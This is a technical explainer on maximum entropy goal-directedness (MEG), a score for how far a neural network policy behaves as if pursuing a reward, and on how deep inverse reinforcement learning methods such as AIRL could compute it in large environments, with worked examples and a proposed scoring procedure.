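# Measuring the goal-directedness of neural network policies with deep inverse reinforcement learning

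## How goal-directedness is scored in a small environment

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of some outcome. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The policy is typically a trained neural network, and no goal is written explicitly in its parameters. An outsider therefore has to work out whether the network pursues a goal, and how strongly.

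*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The motive was partly philosophical and partly practical, since many of the harms that people fear from AI involve systems that pursue goals. Roughly, MEG measures how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming it pursues some reward than by guessing at random. A computer can calculate this closely in a small environment, but in a large one neural networks have to replace the exact steps. Deep inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour, is the obvious source for those networks.

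### Policies, rewards and the inverse problem

The standard model of an environment is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each starting state, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action (this is what "Markov" means). It also has a *reward function*, which MacDermott and colleagues call a "utility function", that gives a number to each state, or to each state and action. A run of the policy produces a sequence of states and actions. In MEG, the total reward $R$ is the sum of the rewards over a fixed number of steps $n$, without the discount factor that many treatments use to shrink later rewards.

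The running example is a mouse at the centre of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves once. The states of interest are the two positions of the cheese, the actions are left and right, and the reward is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. One possible policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

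Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that does well on a given reward function, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain given behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL suits tasks like driving, which people can easily demonstrate but would struggle to specify as a formula.

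The inverse problem has no unique answer because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). One of them is always the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Some differences between candidates are harmless (doubling every reward never changes which policy is best). Others would change which actions are best, but only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

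The most popular method for handling suboptimal actions is Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy IRL, which models the demonstrator as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The model treats a suboptimal action as a random slip, so the action doesn't rule out the hypothesis that the demonstrator wants the reward. Without the bonus, an action would have probability zero under every reward for which it was suboptimal, and observing it once would rule out all of those rewards.

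IRL returns a reward for any behaviour, even pure noise, but the reward alone does not show how well it explains the behaviour. MEG uses most of the same methods and measures how good the explanation is.

### Goals as an aid to prediction

The reason for measuring predictive quality comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes a strategy for predicting what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it, working out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and expecting the system to do that. Any system for which the strategy works is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". On this view, ascribing a goal to a network is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the network does, and doesn't require finding a goal inside it.

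*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also starts from the role of goals in prediction, but concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. With MEG, the observer does have to choose which variables the reward may depend on, and this choice can change the score a lot. Once the variables are chosen, the rest of the measurement is calculation.

### The definition

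Measuring goal-directedness with Dennett's idea requires predicting how a system with a given goal would behave. The goal alone doesn't settle this, since a skilled mouse and a clumsy one may both be after the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make a separate prediction for each level of competence. For a reward function $r$ and an expected total reward $u$ that at least one policy can attain, they use the most random policy among those that attain exactly $u$. Choosing the most random one adds no assumptions beyond "this system gets $u$ on $r$".

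"Most random" here means having the highest causal entropy, which is the expected value of $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over runs of the policy. It includes only the randomness in the choice of action given what the agent has already seen. The entropy of whole runs would also include the randomness of the environment, and maximising it would have the unintended effect of favouring actions with uncertain outcomes.

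Repeating the choice for every attainable $u$ gives a family of predicting policies, $\Pi_r$. The score of the studied policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_r(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_r}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The studied policy $\pi$ generates the runs. At each step the first logarithm is the credit that the predicting policy $\hat\pi$ earns for the probability it gave to the action that $\pi$ actually took, and the second is what a uniform guess would have earned. The score is the total difference for whichever member of the family predicts best. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. For someone who has recorded runs and no access to $\pi$ itself, the average over the recordings can replace the expectation.

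That is *known-utility* MEG, for one reward function given in advance. Often there is no particular reward to test. *Unknown-utility* MEG is the highest score that any reward function in some class $\mathcal{R}$ achieves:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)=\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\mathrm{MEG}_r(\pi)$$

If the mouse's reward can depend only on whether it gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidate reward functions: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or the two are equally good. For a neural network playing a video game, the candidates might include every reward function that another neural network can represent.

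### Soft-optimal policies

In a Markov decision process, the maximum over the whole family $\Pi_r$ can be found by searching over a single number, the rationality parameter $\beta$. MacDermott and colleagues, building on Ziebart's results, prove that each attainable $u$ has exactly one most-random policy, and that all of these policies have the same form, called *soft-optimal*, and differ only in $\beta$.

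A soft-optimal policy favours actions in proportion to the exponential of their soft value. To find the soft values one starts at the last step and works backwards:

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\right],\qquad V_t(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_t(s,a)\big)$$

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\exp\big(\beta\,(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s))\big)$$

At the last step there is no future, so $Q_n(s,a)$ is just the reward. This backward pass is called *soft value iteration*. It differs from ordinary dynamic programming only in replacing the maximum over action values with a logarithm of summed exponentials, which is a smooth approximation to the maximum. $V_t(s)$ equals the average of $Q_t$ under the soft-optimal policy plus a bonus for randomness, which is $1/\beta$ times the policy's entropy in that state.

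At $\beta=0$ the policy is uniform. As $\beta$ grows, the policy concentrates on the best actions, and in the limit it picks only among actions that tie for best. When $\beta$ is negative, the policy favours bad actions in the same way.

A two-move version of the mouse problem shows how the recursion works. The mouse gets +1 if both moves are towards the cheese and −1 otherwise. Setting $\beta=\log 2\approx 0.69$ makes $\exp(\beta x)$ equal to $2^x$.

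After a correct first move, the two second moves are worth +1 and −1, so the soft value there is $\log(2+\tfrac12)/\log 2\approx 1.32$. After a wrong first move, both second moves are worth −1, and the soft value is $\log(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)/\log 2=0$. (It is 0 and not −1 because nothing hangs on the second move any more, and the recursion gives full credit for randomising over it.)

At the first step, the correct move has probability $2.5/(2.5+1)\approx 0.71$. At the second step, after a correct start, it has probability $2/(2+\tfrac12)=0.8$. With the same $\beta$, the predicted mouse is therefore less reliable on its first move, when success still depends on what it does next.

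### Scoring the mouse

Back to a single move, and a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The soft-optimal policy goes towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}$$

The best predictor of something that happens 80% of the time is a forecast of 80%, so set this equal to 0.8. That gives $e^{2\beta}=4$, or $\beta=\log 2$. The expected credit for the forecast is

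$$0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2\approx -0.50$$

and a uniform guess earns $\log\tfrac12\approx-0.69$ whatever the mouse does. The score is $-0.50-(-0.69)=0.19$ nats.

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the forecast becomes certain as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Its log-probability approaches 0, so the score is $0-(-0.69)=0.69$ nats, which is $\log 2$, or one bit. Raising the mouse's reliability from 80% to 100% more than triples the score.

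### What the score responds to

The first property of MEG that matters for learned networks is that the score doesn't depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying the reward by any nonzero number $a$, or adding a constant $b$ to the total, leaves every policy's score unchanged. This is because the most random policy with expected reward $u$ is also the most random policy with expected reward $au+b$ under the rescaled reward, so the two rewards have the same family of predicting policies.

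If $\beta$ is fixed at 1 instead of searched over, the score depends on the scale of the reward. According to MacDermott and colleagues, fixing it this way is common practice in deep IRL. For the mouse that always reaches the cheese, the expected credit is then −0.13 with the original reward and −0.018 with the doubled one, so the mouse appears more goal-directed toward the doubled reward than toward the original. For the 80% mouse, the values are about −0.53 and −0.82, and the second is worse than tossing a coin. Any method that learns a reward without also getting its scale right will have this problem.

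The multiplier can also be negative. A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, with $\beta=-\log 2$. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that reliably bad performance is no more accidental than reliably good performance. They suggest that the score could be made negative when the policy does worse than random, to distinguish the two.

MEG is never below zero, because every family $\Pi_r$ includes the uniform policy, which is also the baseline. It is never above the sum over decisions of the logarithm of the number of actions, because log-probabilities are at most zero. This upper bound is $n\log|A|$ when every step offers the same choice, and a policy reaches it if it is the unique optimal policy. Ties reduce the score. If two of four actions are equally good at some step, the best predictor splits its probability evenly between them, and a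 policy that always takes one of the two scores at most $\log 4-\log 2=\log 2$ there. The maximum score is therefore low for a goal that is easy to satisfy in many ways.

The maximum MEG also rises with the length of the task. It is 0.69 nats for one move with two available actions, and 13.9 nats for ten moves with four available actions each. One can read MEG as the weight of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and longer runs can provide more of it. A raw score of 5 nats is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the task and the number of actions.

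Third, goal-directedness requires causal influence. If a policy's actions can't affect the variables the reward depends on, all policies have the same expected reward. The most random of them is the uniform policy, so the score is zero. For example, the mouse scores zero for pursuing good weather because it can't affect the weather.

One more property follows from the soft value recursion. Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy gives $\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)=\beta\,(Q_t-V_t)$. If one substitutes the recursion for $Q_t$ and adds up over a run, the soft value at each later step appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and on average these cancel. Only the rewards and the soft value at the start remain. Gleave and Toyer carry out this derivation for maximum causal entropy IRL; with $\beta$ written in, and no discounting, it gives

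$$\mathrm{MEG}_r(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-V_\beta\big)+n\log|A|$$

where $V_\beta$ is the average soft value of the starting state. (At $\beta=0$, where $V_\beta$ has no value, the whole expression is zero.) For the 80% mouse, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=0.8-0.2=0.6$ and $V_\beta\approx1.32$, so the first term is $0.69\times(0.6-1.32)\approx-0.50$, as before.

For a known reward, the only thing this formula requires measuring about the studied policy is its expected reward. A mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right has an expected reward of 0.6, the same as a mouse that finds it 80% of the time on either side, so both score 0.19 on this reward. $V_\beta$ is harder to obtain, since it depends on the whole environment.

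### Two algorithms

The formula leads directly to a procedure for a known reward, Algorithm 1 in the MEG paper. The slope of the quantity inside the maximum, as $\beta$ varies, is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[R]$$

which is the studied policy's expected reward minus the predicting policy's. If the studied policy earns more, $\beta$ is too low and should go up; if it earns less, $\beta$ should come down. The steps are:

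1. Choose a starting $\beta$ and a step size.
2. Run soft value iteration to get the soft values for this $\beta$, and from them the soft-optimal policy.
3. Compute the expected reward of both policies, and move $\beta$ by the step size times the difference.
4. Repeat from step 2 until $\beta$ settles, then return the score.

For the 80% mouse, $\beta$ starts at 0 and the step size is 1. The predicting policy is initially a coin toss with expected reward 0. The difference between the mouse's expected reward and the policy's is 0.6, so $\beta$ moves to 0.6. The predicting policy now earns 0.537, which reduces the difference to 0.063 and moves $\beta$ to 0.663. The next two updates bring $\beta$ to 0.683 and 0.689, approaching $\log 2\approx0.693$. The function being maximized is concave in $\beta$, so the updates can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. For the perfect mouse, $\beta$ increases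 without bound and the computed score approaches 0.69 but never reaches it, which doesn't matter in practice.

Algorithm 2 handles an unknown reward by representing it as a differentiable function $r_\theta$, such as a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and adjusting both $\theta$ and $\beta$ on each pass. The update for $\theta$ compares the average gradient of the total reward $R_\theta$ over runs of the studied policy with the average over runs of the predicting policy. In effect, it raises the reward for whatever the studied policy does more often than predicted and lowers it for whatever that policy does less often. When the predicting policy matches the studied one, the two averages are equal and the updates stop.

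Anyone who implements Algorithm 2 from the printed page should watch out for two things. Line 8 reads $\theta\leftarrow\beta+\alpha g_\theta$, which is a typo: the update should start from $\theta$. Less obviously, differentiating the formula above with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta R_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta]\big)$$

and the printed gradient lacks the leading $\beta$. While $\beta$ is positive, the omission only changes the length of the step. If $\beta$ ever turns negative, it sends $\theta$ in the wrong direction. A simple way out is to fix $\beta$ at 1 and let the network find its own scale, since multiplying the reward by some number has exactly the same effect on the soft-optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by it. (This is not the shortcut that went wrong earlier, because here the scale of the reward is itself part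 of the search.) The update is then the ordinary gradient of maximum causal entropy IRL in Gleave and Toyer's primer, and Algorithm 2 amounts to running IRL and keeping the final quality of fit.

### What the calculation needs

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on a 40-square gridworld, where every step is easy to carry out, but each step becomes more demanding as the environment grows.

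Soft value iteration has to compute an exact value for every state and action, and recompute them whenever $\beta$ or the reward changes. An 84 by 84 greyscale image with 256 levels per pixel has $256^{7056}$ possible values. When there are too many states to sweep over, a network has to learn the soft values from sampled transitions. This method lacks the convergence guarantees that Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes for exact dynamic programming.

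The algorithms also need the expected reward of the predicting policy, which recordings of the studied policy don't provide. In a gridworld, one can compute it by summing over all the states. When that sum is infeasible, one has to run each new predicting policy in the environment or a simulator, and a finite number of runs gives only a noisy estimate.

Finally, computing the unknown-utility score requires finding the best reward in the class. When only a neural network can represent the candidate rewards, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, and its result is then a lower bound on the score.

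## The case for scaling the score with deep inverse reinforcement learning

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that their approach "may be amenable to scaling up using deep neural networks". They are comparing it with an earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), which uses Bayesian IRL to calculate the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". A Bayesian method has to place a prior over the candidate goals and sum over them, whereas Algorithm 2 only needs a gradient, which can be computed for a large neural network as well as a small one.

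In a large environment, the gradient is still a difference between two averages over runs. The error in each average depends on the number of runs and how much they vary, not directly on the number of states. Estimating the averages requires running policies in the environment and recording the variables the reward depends on, but not a formula for the transition probabilities. The developers of a network trained in a simulator can usually do this.

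A search that fails to find the best reward still gives a lower bound on the score. Suppose the search stops at a mediocre reward, and the soft-optimal policy for that reward predicts the studied policy's actions 5 nats better than uniform guessing over ten moves with four actions each. Whatever better rewards the search missed, the studied policy's true score is between 5 nats and the maximum of 13.9. This bound requires exact soft values, and MacDermott and colleagues call it an "approximate" lower bound when the values are estimated. In both cases, a high result is much more informative than a low one, which may only mean that the search went badly.

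MacDermott and colleagues already used a neural network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to represent the unknown reward in their experiments. The environment was CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where the agent has to reach a corner while avoiding a cliff, and where wind sometimes moves it one square too far. As the policies took more random actions, both the known-utility and unknown-utility scores fell towards zero. The researchers then widened the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal policy for each version. The known-utility score fell as the goal widened, because a wider goal is easier to reach. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, and the network could represent a reward for those squares alone.

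That result shows why learning a reward is useful, since a learned reward can describe a policy better than the reward that the policy is optimal for. MacDermott and colleagues hope eventually to let the reward depend on a network's hidden states as well as its surroundings. They also warn that the computation may well be intractable in high-dimensional settings, and describe their experiments as preliminary.

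### How IRL left the gridworld

IRL researchers had already faced the same scaling problem. Ziebart's method learns a weighted sum of features that someone has to choose in advance. In 2015 Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network but still calculated values exactly. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) write in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Wulfmeier's group evaluated the method only on simple domains where value iteration is tractable. The MEG experiments are at roughly this stage, since they use a neural reward in an environment small enough to solve.

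Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2016, then removed the need for value iteration. It trains a policy alongside the reward and uses the policy's runs in place of the exact average over soft-optimal behaviour. This made the method usable on high-dimensional tasks with unknown dynamics, but it needed regularisation specific to each domain and treated a whole run as a single example.

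Finn and colleagues also showed in 2016 that one could recast the problem as a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces samples and the other learns to distinguish them from real data. Their argument was theoretical. When Fu and colleagues implemented the method, it was ineffective on every benchmark except the simplest, a pendulum. The classifier had to classify whole runs, and it easily overfitted. Fu and colleagues replaced it with AIRL, which classifies one step at a time.

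### The discriminator and the imitator

AIRL starts with recorded runs of the studied policy $\pi$ and trains two things against each other. The imitator is a policy $\mu$ that learns to behave like $\pi$. The discriminator is a classifier that takes a state and an action and gives the probability that they came from $\pi$ and not from $\mu$. It has a particular form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\mu(a\mid s)}$$

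The only part to learn is $f$, a neural network. The imitator's probability $\mu(a\mid s)$ is already available, so the algorithm simply fills it in. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the imitator in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust $f$ by logistic regression, so that $D$ is high on the studied policy's steps and low on the imitator's.
3. Give each of the imitator's steps the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$.
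4. Improve the imitator on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and return to step 1.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\mu(a\mid s)$, because $D/(1-D)$ is $\exp f$ divided by $\mu$. Summed over a run and averaged over runs, the $-\log\mu$ term is the imitator's causal entropy. The imitator therefore maximises $f$ plus a bonus for randomness, and for any fixed $f$ its optimum is the soft-optimal policy with $\beta=1$.

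Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and the imitator starts by tossing a coin. Given equal amounts of data from both, a step towards the cheese came from the mouse with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.5)\approx0.62$, and a step away from it with probability $0.2/(0.2+0.5)\approx0.29$. For $D$ to give these values, $\exp f$ has to equal the mouse's own probabilities, 0.8 for the step towards the cheese and 0.2 for the step away. The imitator's rewards are then $\log(0.8/0.5)\approx0.47$ and $\log(0.2/0.5)\approx-0.92$, which push it towards the cheese. Once it also goes there 80% of the time, both rewards are zero and nothing changes.

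With more than one move there is a complication, because the two policies may visit different states. A perfect discriminator then has $\exp f(s,a)$ equal to $\pi(a\mid s)$ times the ratio of how often $\pi$ and $\mu$ visit $s$. The ratio becomes 1 when the imitator matches the studied policy. At that point the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which requires $\exp f=\mu=\pi$, and so

$$f^*(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

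### Why the discriminator's accuracy is not a score

The discriminator's accuracy can't be used to measure goal-directedness, because it only reflects how different the two policies are at that moment. Against the coin-tossing imitator, the best strategy is to attribute every step towards the cheese to the 80% mouse and every other step to the imitator, which is right 65% of the time. If the studied mouse instead tosses a coin and the imitator begins at 80%, the best possible accuracy is again 65%. In both cases accuracy drops to 50% when imitation succeeds, although the first studied mouse has a MEG of 0.19 nats and the second has a MEG of zero.

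The average of $f$ looks more promising, since $f$ ends up as a log-probability and MEG consists of log-probabilities. However, these are the probabilities that the studied policy gives to its own actions, so comparing them with a uniform guess measures how far the policy is from random, for whatever reason. For example, the mouse that always finds the cheese on the left, but only 60% of the time on the right, would get

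$$\log 2+\tfrac12\,(0.6\log0.6+0.4\log0.4)\approx0.36$$

The policy's MEG for the cheese is only 0.19 nats. The remaining 0.17 nats come from a habit of treating left and right differently, which no reward for cheese can predict. The imitator ends up with the same habits, so a scorer must not use it as the predicting policy.

### Separating the reward from the value

As a reward, then, $f$ amounts to an instruction to do what $\pi$ does. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled", because it combines what the policy is after with the way this particular environment makes it go about getting it. They therefore split $f$ into two learned functions:

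$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor (1 if there is no discounting). The first function, $g$, is the reward, and it depends only on the state. The other two terms form a *shaping* term. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding a term of this form to a reward never changes which policy is optimal, so it can absorb the part of $f$ that isn't about the goal.

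The two-move mouse from earlier shows how the split works. It gets the cheese only if both moves are right. To make $\beta$ equal to 1, let the cheese be worth $\log 2\approx0.69$ and missing it $-0.69$. Nothing rewards the mouse at the starting position, so $g$ is zero there. The soft value is $\log3.5\approx1.25$ at the start, $\log2.5\approx0.92$ after a correct first move and 0 after a wrong one. If $h$ equals the soft value, then for a correct first move

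$$f=0+0.92-1.25\approx-0.34$$

and $\exp(-0.34)\approx0.71$, which is the probability that the soft value recursion gave. The preference for the correct first move is entirely in $h$. The reward $g$ contains only the cheese.

Fu and colleagues prove that the split comes out this way whenever the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the transitions meet a further condition on which states can follow which. At the optimum, $g$ is then the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ is the soft value plus a constant. In a random environment, $f$ is only a noisy one-sample estimate of the log-probability, because $s'$ is one of several states that might have come next.

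Scoring is a separate reason to use a state-only $g$. If the reward could depend freely on the actions, it could favor whichever action the policy takes in each state, and every deterministic policy would get the maximum score.

### What AIRL achieved

The smallest experiment in the AIRL paper used random environments with 16 states and four actions that gave a reward only for acting from one state. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but a shaped version when it could also depend on the action. Fu and colleagues then changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies on both learned rewards. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the other did only marginally better than random actions.

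The larger experiments used simulated bodies with continuous movements. AIRL received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward, which was hidden from it. For comparison, Fu and colleagues ran generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method with a similar pair of networks that copies behaviour without recovering a reward. The numbers are average returns under the true reward over five runs:

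| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | AIRL, reward on state and action | AIRL, state-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 891.9 |

AIRL with the unrestricted reward does about as well as GAIL, so recovering a reward hardly reduces performance. The last column, for the state-only reward, matters more for goal-directedness, and its results are weaker. The imitator reached 71% of the demonstrator's return on Ant, a four-legged body, and 49% on Half-Cheetah.

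Fu and colleagues ran two transfer experiments to test whether the reward was useful without the imitator. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze, and a wall was moved between training and testing to block the old route. Only the policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the target consistently. In the second, they shrank and disabled two of the Ant's legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the body round and crawled with its hind legs, for an average return of 130.3. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact body got −58.8 when transferred directly. A policy trained on the true reward got 315.5, so the recovered reward was useful but not as good as the true one.

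These experiments are encouraging because computing MEG also requires training a new policy on the learned reward. Two details in the appendix make them less encouraging. In the continuous tasks, $g$ was a linear function, and only the shaping term was a neural network. Fu and colleagues also report that rewards from the end of training are difficult to optimise from scratch, because they overfit to the imitator's current behaviour. They reduced the effect by training the discriminator on a mixture of samples from the last 20 iterations.

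Later researchers had trouble reproducing good transfer with AIRL. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithms used with AIRL, not to AIRL itself. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh runs of the current imitator, and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs less data because it reuses old runs. In three maze transfers and two with altered Ants, this combination performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Performance was poor when they also used SAC to learn the reward. SAC is convenient for MEG because it already maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, and so aims at a soft-optimal policy.

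### Deep IRL in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved to harder tasks, and AIRL now often serves as a baseline. *GRACE* (2025) presents a method in which a language model writes the reward as code, and compares it with AIRL on four simulated bodies. With 200 demonstrations, AIRL's average returns were 2,028 on Hopper, 2,108 on Walker, 4,308 on Ant and 6,512 on Humanoid, compared with 2,212, 2,675, 6,239 and 6,455 for PPO trained on the true reward. AIRL's return ranged from 69% of PPO's on Ant to 101% on Humanoid. The GRACE method did much better than AIRL on Ant (5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model) and worse on Humanoid.

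Robot manipulation is another common test. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports that new policies trained on its recovered rewards achieve the best or nearly the best final performance in most settings. The tasks include mazes and a simulated kitchen where a robot arm completes a series of chores. For a pushing task and a robot hand that manipulates a pen, the reward only had to distinguish good runs from bad ones, which is an easier test.

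Other work relaxes assumptions about the data. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) learns rewards for four simulated bodies from recorded data, with as few as one demonstration. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles risk-averse demonstrators and models the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. This matters for MEG because its predicting policies differ only in their expected reward, so MEG could only imperfectly describe the goal of a policy that gave up some average reward to avoid disasters.

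These tasks are far more complex than a 40-square grid, but they still fall short of the systems people most want to measure, such as language models and policies that play video games. The bigger problem is that a high return shows only that a policy trained on the recovered reward does well at the task, while MEG depends on whether it takes the same actions as the studied policy. For example, two gaits can earn identical returns by covering the same ground at the same speed, yet move the legs in a different order, so one would predict the other poorly.

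### A procedure for scoring a large network

No published source sets out the whole calculation, but it follows from the definition of MEG and the way AIRL works. Someone who wanted to score a trained network could proceed like this:

1. Freeze the network, so that its policy doesn't change during the measurement. Choose the state variables that the reward may depend on, and the number of steps $n$ in a run.
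2. Collect runs of the policy and divide them into three sets, for learning the reward, choosing $\beta$ and computing the score. Keep each run whole, because neighbouring steps resemble each other.
3. Run AIRL on the first set with a state-only $g$. Keep $g$, and discard $h$ and the imitator.
4. For each of several values of $\beta$, train a new soft-optimal policy $\hat\pi_\beta$ from scratch on $g$. In SAC this means setting the weight on the entropy bonus to $1/\beta$.
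5. On the second set, find the $\beta$ whose policy gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability.
6. On the third set, compute the score with that policy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MEG}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\log\hat\pi_\beta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)+\log|A|\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of runs in the third set. The value $\beta=0$ should be among the candidates, since it needs no training and scores exactly zero.

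Several values of $\beta$ are worth trying, even though AIRL's equations assume that it is 1, because the equations hold at the optimum and a real training run stops somewhere else. Fu and colleagues also set the weight on their entropy regulariser to 0.1 for some tasks and 1.0 for another, so it would be rash to rely on the scale of $g$. The search needn't be long, because comparing the two policies' expected rewards, as in Algorithm 1, shows whether the next $\beta$ should be higher or lower.

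Most deep IRL methods discount later rewards, but MEG doesn't. With a fixed number of steps, one can set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1. The new policies should then receive the step number as an input, because the soft-optimal action can depend on how many steps remain.

MEG is harder to apply to continuous actions, because it compares the predictor with a uniform choice among $|A|$ actions, and a joint that can apply any force within a range has infinitely many. Dividing each joint's range into bins makes the number finite. With eight joints and ten bins each, the maximum score is $8\log10\approx18.4$ nats per step. Using probability densities instead would leave the score without a maximum, since a density can be arbitrarily high. The choice of bins affects the result, so two networks are comparable only if they use the same bins. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG can depend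 on how finely one describes the decisions.

If the network's training reward is available, it makes sense to run steps 4 to 6 on it as well, which gives an estimate of known-utility MEG without IRL. If the training reward is in the candidate class and predicts the actions better than $g$ does, AIRL has failed to find a better reward, and the higher of the two estimates is the better lower bound.

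### Maximum likelihood without the game

AIRL is not the only way to carry out step 3, and there is a more direct one. Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the highest probability to the recorded actions. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, write its objective as the expected log-probability of the demonstrator's actions under $\pi_\theta$, the soft-optimal policy for the reward with parameters $\theta$. Without discounting, this is

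$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Adding $n\log|A|$ to it gives the quantity that Algorithm 2 maximises when $\beta$ is fixed at 1 and the network sets the scale of the reward, which a network with an adjustable final layer can do.

The method needs no discriminator. It alternates between a round of policy improvement and a gradient step on the reward. The gradient is the same difference of two averages as in Algorithm 2. Chen and colleagues argue that adversarial training is often unstable and that removing the adversarial part helps. Their algorithm, PIRO, also limits how much the reward can change at once. They report that it matches or beats leading methods on simulated robots and on a task that models real animal behaviour.

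Because the policy and the reward change together, the final policy may lag behind the final reward. A scorer should still train fresh policies on that reward, as in steps 4 to 6. But maximum likelihood training maximises the right quantity throughout, whereas AIRL does so only indirectly, through a classifier whose output is uninformative by the end. AIRL has a longer record of experiments, but maximum likelihood is mathematically the better starting point for MEG.

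IQ-Learn goes further and doesn't train a separate reward at all. It learns a single network for the soft values $Q(s,a)$, which determine the policy directly, and one can work backwards to the reward:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right]$$

IQ-Learn is efficient, but its formula lets the reward depend on the action. Setting $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$ therefore reproduces any policy that gives every action some probability, and the mouse with different habits on the left and right would again score 0.36 instead of 0.19. Measuring MEG with IQ-Learn would require restricting it to state-only rewards, which would make it somewhat less simple.

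The f-IRL method is closer to what MEG needs. It learns a reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state. Chen and colleagues show that, in a basic version with state-only rewards, its gradient points in the same direction as the maximum-likelihood IRL gradient.

### Whether anyone has done it

Seven searches of preprints and the wider web, with results judged mainly by title and excerpt, found no study that computes MEG with AIRL or any other deep IRL method in a large environment, though one may exist under a different description. The components have all been tested separately, but the evidence that they would work together is indirect.

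*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) is the closest attempt to move beyond gridworlds. It points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and it tries more complex environments. Its definition also draws on Dennett's intentional stance, but it concentrates on the internals of the policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites MEG but looks for information about goals in a language model's internal representations. It notes that behaviour alone can identify an agent's goal only under assumptions, such as full observability and optimal pursuit of the goal, that are unlikely to hold for language models. MEG, however, requires neither optimal pursuit nor identification of the true goal.

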